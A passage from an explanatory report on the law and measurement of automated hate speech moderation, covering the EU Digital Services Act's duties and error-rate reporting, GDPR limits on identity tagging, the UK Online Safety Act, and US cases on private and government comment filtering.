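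Meta could make fewer wrong removals without becoming more accurate, simply by removing fewer posts. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If one removal in ten was wrong in both periods, wrong removals would have fallen by 54 per cent, from 740,000 to 340,000. To show that the new approach was better, Meta would need to publish the share of removals that were wrong and the amount of hate it missed, measured under the same rules before and after the change.

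Meta's argument was also about the software it had at the time. Its later switch from human reviewers to language models is consistent with that argument if the new models are better at judging hate speech, but Meta's published averages don't show that they are.

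## What does the law require of automated moderation?

No law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States sets a maximum error rate for moderation software. EU law comes closest to dealing with posts flagged by mistake. It requires platforms to tell people why they restricted a post, offer a complaints process that software can't run alone, and publish figures on their software's accuracy. British law concentrates on illegal hate speech that platforms leave up. American law leaves private sites largely free to moderate as they like, but limits what public bodies can filter on their own pages.

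### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. In the text the Council of the EU (2022) agreed, a platform's duties grow with its size. Small firms, with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets, are exempt from several duties. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the most duties.

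| Article | What the platform must do | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its moderation tools in its terms, including algorithmic decision-making, and respect users' fundamental rights when it enforces its rules | Everyone, including small forums |
| 15 | Publish a report at least once a year, with indicators of its software's accuracy and possible error rate | Everyone except small firms |
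| 17 | Give the author reasons for restricting a post or account | Every site that hosts users' posts |
| 20 | Handle complaints free of charge, and not by software alone | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 24 | Send its statements of reasons to a public database | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 40 | Give approved researchers access to data | Very large platforms |

The duties to give reasons and handle complaints apply whether a site removes a post for being illegal or for breaking the site's own rules. This matters because much hate speech is legal. The European Commission describes illegal hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred, which is much narrower than what most forums prohibit.

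Article 14 requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter protects free expression and prohibits discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. A forum whose software removed harmless posts that mention being gay far more often than other harmless posts would struggle to show it met this standard. But Article 14 contains no test or threshold, so a regulator or court would have to decide how large a gap would violate it.

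Article 17 is the most useful provision for someone whose post is wrongly flagged. Suppose a forum removes a comment that quotes "gay people are disgusting" in order to condemn it. The forum must tell the author what it did, which rule it applied and why it thinks the comment broke that rule. It must also say whether software found the comment or helped to decide, and explain how to appeal. The same duty applies when a site demotes posts or suspends payments, so a site that shadowbans someone for breaking its rules is generally breaking the law. The site doesn't have to reveal the software's score or the words that raised it. It also doesn't have to give reasons to authors whose contact details it lacks, or for removing bulk commercial spam.

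Under Article 20, authors have at least six months to complain, and so do people who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint. Software can still make the original decision alone, and the article sets no minimum time for staff to review a complaint. Staff supervision is therefore a weak safeguard if reviewers tend to accept whatever the software recommends.

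Article 23 offers some protection against organised false reporting, which contributed to the removal of the Instagram post about Arabic insults. After a warning, a platform must temporarily stop processing reports from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. This could stop one persistent abuser, but not a hundred people who each report the same post once.

Anyone still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with 70 per cent of them. People rarely take a dispute this far unless they feel strongly, so the rate among all decisions of this kind is probably much lower.

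Meta promised in December 2026 to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The promise averts a possible fine, but Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the promise does not solve the problem of wrongful account suspensions.

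### What TikTok's error figure reveals

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals on a standard form. The first reports in this format were due in February 2026.

In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU for breaking its rules, 94.1 per cent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's account of TikTok's latest report. The account gives no error rate, but for the previous six months the same outlet reported a precision of 97.6 per cent for TikTok's automated decisions. If precision stayed the same, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were wrong, or nearly 13,000 a day.

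The 97.6 per cent covers every kind of violation, so it says very little about hate speech. Here is how 100,000 automated removals could produce it:

| | Removals | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 1,400 | 98.6% |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,400 | 97.6% |

With these invented numbers, a platform could be wrong about half its hate speech removals and still report a precision of 97.6 per cent.

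The reported error rate also depends on how a platform finds its mistakes. The Commission's form requires a description of the method but doesn't prescribe one. If a platform counted only removals reversed on appeal, and only a quarter of wrongly treated authors appealed, a reported error rate of 2.4 per cent would mean a true rate of 9.6 per cent. A change of method can also make trends meaningless. TikTok (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2 per cent for the first half of 2025. The later drop to 97.6 per cent might mean that errors tripled, or only that the company changed what it measured.

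The form also requires recall, which a platform can't calculate from removed posts alone. It has to check a sample of the posts it left up.

The 97.6 per cent isn't broken down by group either. Very large platforms must report accuracy for each official EU language, but not for posts about gay people, Muslims or disabled people. On the form, they are only invited to describe, "where possible", how errors vary between demographic or other groups. The requirement to report separately on each moderation system, such as each classifier, may be more useful in practice. A company with a dedicated hate speech classifier should have to publish that classifier's precision, but a company that uses one model for everything can report a single figure.

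Platforms also face pressure to be fast. Under an EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech, they report how quickly they review content that users flag. TikTok reviewed 88.7 per cent within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today. It received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, covering 30,128 separate items. A platform could review reports faster by letting software decide more cases, whether or not the software's decisions were correct.

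### Can outsiders check the figures?

The DSA's public database records the reasons for individual moderation decisions and whether the platform used software. It doesn't contain the posts, so researchers can use it to count the decisions a platform attributed to hate speech, but not to judge whether the removed comments were hateful.

Under Article 40, approved researchers can ask for data that isn't public if they need it to study systemic risks, which include discrimination and harm to free expression. In principle, they could request a random sample of removed posts in which people describe themselves, which no audit has yet had. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect personal data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security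 or confidential information.

Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at non-profit groups, access to data that anyone can see on a platform, but they have had difficulty obtaining even this. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to provide adequate access, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

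### When a tag becomes sensitive data

A platform that wanted to report errors by group would first have to find the posts that mention each group, for example with an identity-group tagger. Doing so may bring the platform under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, among other traits, unless an exception applies. Data are personal if they relate to an identifiable person, and a username can be enough to identify someone.

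A "sexual orientation" tag on the comment "I am gay" reveals the author's orientation, but the same tag on "Gay people are disgusting" does not. If the forum stores the tag with the username, anyone with access to the database can search for gay members. A member with 200 comments tagged "Muslim" might also appear to be Muslim, even if no single comment says so.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly in cases about inferred traits:

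- In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to appear online. The name of a spouse or partner can reveal a person's sexual orientation indirectly, and the Court held that this is enough for Article 9 to apply.
- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that data about visits to certain websites and apps can be sensitive. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company wanted to learn it.
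- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, although a customer may be buying for someone else.

None of these cases involved moderation tags. A forum could argue that its tags describe words and that it never uses them to draw conclusions about members. The 2023 ruling weakens that argument, since the company's purpose made no difference. It also suggests that a mistaken tag can be sensitive data, for example if it makes the author of "my brother is gay" look gay. The legal risk is greatest when a forum keeps tags with accounts, and much smaller when it keeps only totals.

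One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Writing "I am gay" on a forum that anyone can read probably counts, but writing it in a members-only group probably doesn't. The exception doesn't cover a comment that reveals a colleague's sexuality, because the colleague didn't publish it. It also doesn't allow a company to seek out more information about someone who has made such information public. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that a man's public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation to personalise advertising.

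Another ruling, *Russmedia* (2025), pushes sites towards more scanning. It concerned a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the operator of an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before they appear, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent. Whether this reasoning extends to ordinary forum posts is unsettled. If it does, a forum might have to look for sensitive data to protect people from its publication.

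The DSA also bars platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, so a forum can't let advertisers target members whose comments carry the tag "Muslim".

### Did the Digital Omnibus make bias checks easier?

The Digital Omnibus made bias checks easier, but under strict conditions. The EU's AI Act already let developers process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only in systems it classes as high-risk, which do not include ordinary comment moderation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both the AI Act and the GDPR, in a package accompanied by its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 2026, extends the permission to other AI systems. Legislators kept the condition that the processing be strictly necessary, which the Commission had wanted to relax. The amendment did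 not change Article 9 of the GDPR.

A forum that wants to use this permission must show that other data, such as invented or anonymous text, would not be enough. It must also restrict who can see the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. An identity-swap test on invented sentences uses nobody's personal data, so it is the obvious place to start. Checking how the classifier treats members' real comments is harder to do with invented text, so the new permission should help most there.

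### The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

The UK kept the GDPR's rule on sensitive data after it left the EU. The Data Protection Act 2018 includes an exception for monitoring equality of treatment, which may cover a bias check on a classifier.

Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required sites to take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. These kinds include stirring up hatred over race, religion or sexual orientation, and racially or religiously aggravated harassment. Sites that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal content, including abuse and incitement to hatred over race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment.

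Sites must have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, but the Act does not require every platform above a certain size to publish an error rate, as the DSA does. Sites therefore have a stronger incentive to remove posts than to leave them up. A regulator can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue for failing in its safety duties, while a person whose harmless post is removed can usually complain only to the site itself.

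Ofcom, the regulator, has been cautious about automated detection of hate speech. In its first codes of practice, in December 2024, it recommended software that finds known images of child sexual abuse and links to such material, but it let sites choose how to find hate speech. In June 2025 it proposed wider use of automated detection for material such as terrorist content, fraud and encouragement of suicide, but hate speech was not among the main targets. The Act requires Ofcom to consider accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias before it recommends such technology. Judging by the audits, a hate speech classifier that removed posts by itself would struggle to meet all three criteria.

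Tonneau and colleagues argue that the maximum fines under such laws are already high enough that companies would rationally pay for moderation, but only if regulators enforce them. They compared the cost of moderating German tweets with the fines of up to €50 million under Germany's earlier Network Enforcement Act. Preventing 80 per cent of engagement with hateful tweets in German would have cost about $21 million a year.

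### Private sites in the United States

American law treats a private site's moderation much like a newspaper's choice of what to print. Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views in them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, but its majority opinion treated the choice of which posts to include in a feed as expression that the First Amendment protects. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields sites from most lawsuits over removals. A gay American therefore has little legal recourse when a private forum removes their harmless post, even if the software is biased.

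The same principle makes it difficult for states to require platforms to moderate more or to disclose more about how they moderate. New York's Hateful Conduct Law requires platforms to accept and answer complaints about hateful posts. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, compares this to forcing people to endorse the state's moral judgements, and argues that courts are likely to strike down most such rules. Mei regrets this result because it detaches the First Amendment from its democratic purposes. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court already blocked parts of a Californian law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate hate speech. American platforms therefore publish some information for Europeans that a US state might not be able to make them publish at home.

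It is less clear whether a decision by software deserves the same protection. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what that means. She questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice in that case. The Court did not decide the point. A forum that writes its own definition, tests the model against it and reviews the results would have a stronger claim to protection than one that lets a model decide what counts as hateful.

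### Filters on government pages

Public bodies are in a very different position because the First Amendment restricts them directly. The leading case is *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (2024), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, had banned off-topic comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. It lacked the staff to read every comment, so it used keyword filters that hid any comment containing words such as "animal", "testing" or "cruel", usually without telling the author.

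Campaigners against animal experiments sued after the filters hid many of their comments. Under a picture of a cell infected with COVID-19, one had written that it was time for an open conversation about the animal testing NIH funds.

The court classed the comment threads as a limited public forum, a space that a government opens for particular subjects. Officials may restrict the subjects there, but the restrictions must be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. The judges found NIH's filters unreasonable for several reasons:

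1. Many of NIH's posts were about animal research, so comments on animal testing were often on topic. The filters would have hidden "animal testing on zebrafish is cruel" under a photograph of an anaesthetised zebrafish's eye.
2. NIH had never defined "off-topic", even for its own moderators.
3. The filters ignored context. One listed word was enough to hide a long and relevant comment.
4. Nobody at NIH checked the hidden comments or routinely reviewed the word list, and users had little chance of getting a comment restored.

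The judges contrasted this with a case about pornography filters in public libraries. Those filters also blocked harmless sites by mistake, but a reader could ask a librarian to unblock one.

A city that hid every comment containing "gay" or "Muslim" to keep out abuse would be open to much the same criticism. The filter would hide "My gay son loved this" under the city's own post about a Pride parade. A classifier that evaluated the whole comment would avoid the crudest mistakes, but the city would still need a clear definition of abuse and a way for people to find out about a wrong decision and get it reversed.

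The ruling may not lead to better filters. In his blog post *Government Agencies Can’t Use Dumb Word Filters to Screen Social Media Comments*, law professor Eric Goldman predicts that agencies will close their comments altogether, which would silence the campaigners and everyone else.

NIH's guidelines also banned "discriminatory language", but the campaigners did not challenge that rule. The court left open whether the choice of keywords discriminated against a viewpoint, though it observed that words such as "torture" and "cruel" skewed the filtering against critics of animal testing. That question matters even more for hate speech, because in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) the Supreme Court held that giving offence is a viewpoint and struck down a ban on registering trademarks that disparage people. The leader of an Asian American rock band, The Slants, won the case. He had chosen the name to reclaim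 a slur. American officials can still act against threats and harassment, but a filter for hateful opinions on a government page would be legally risky even if it made no mistakes, because it would single out a viewpoint.
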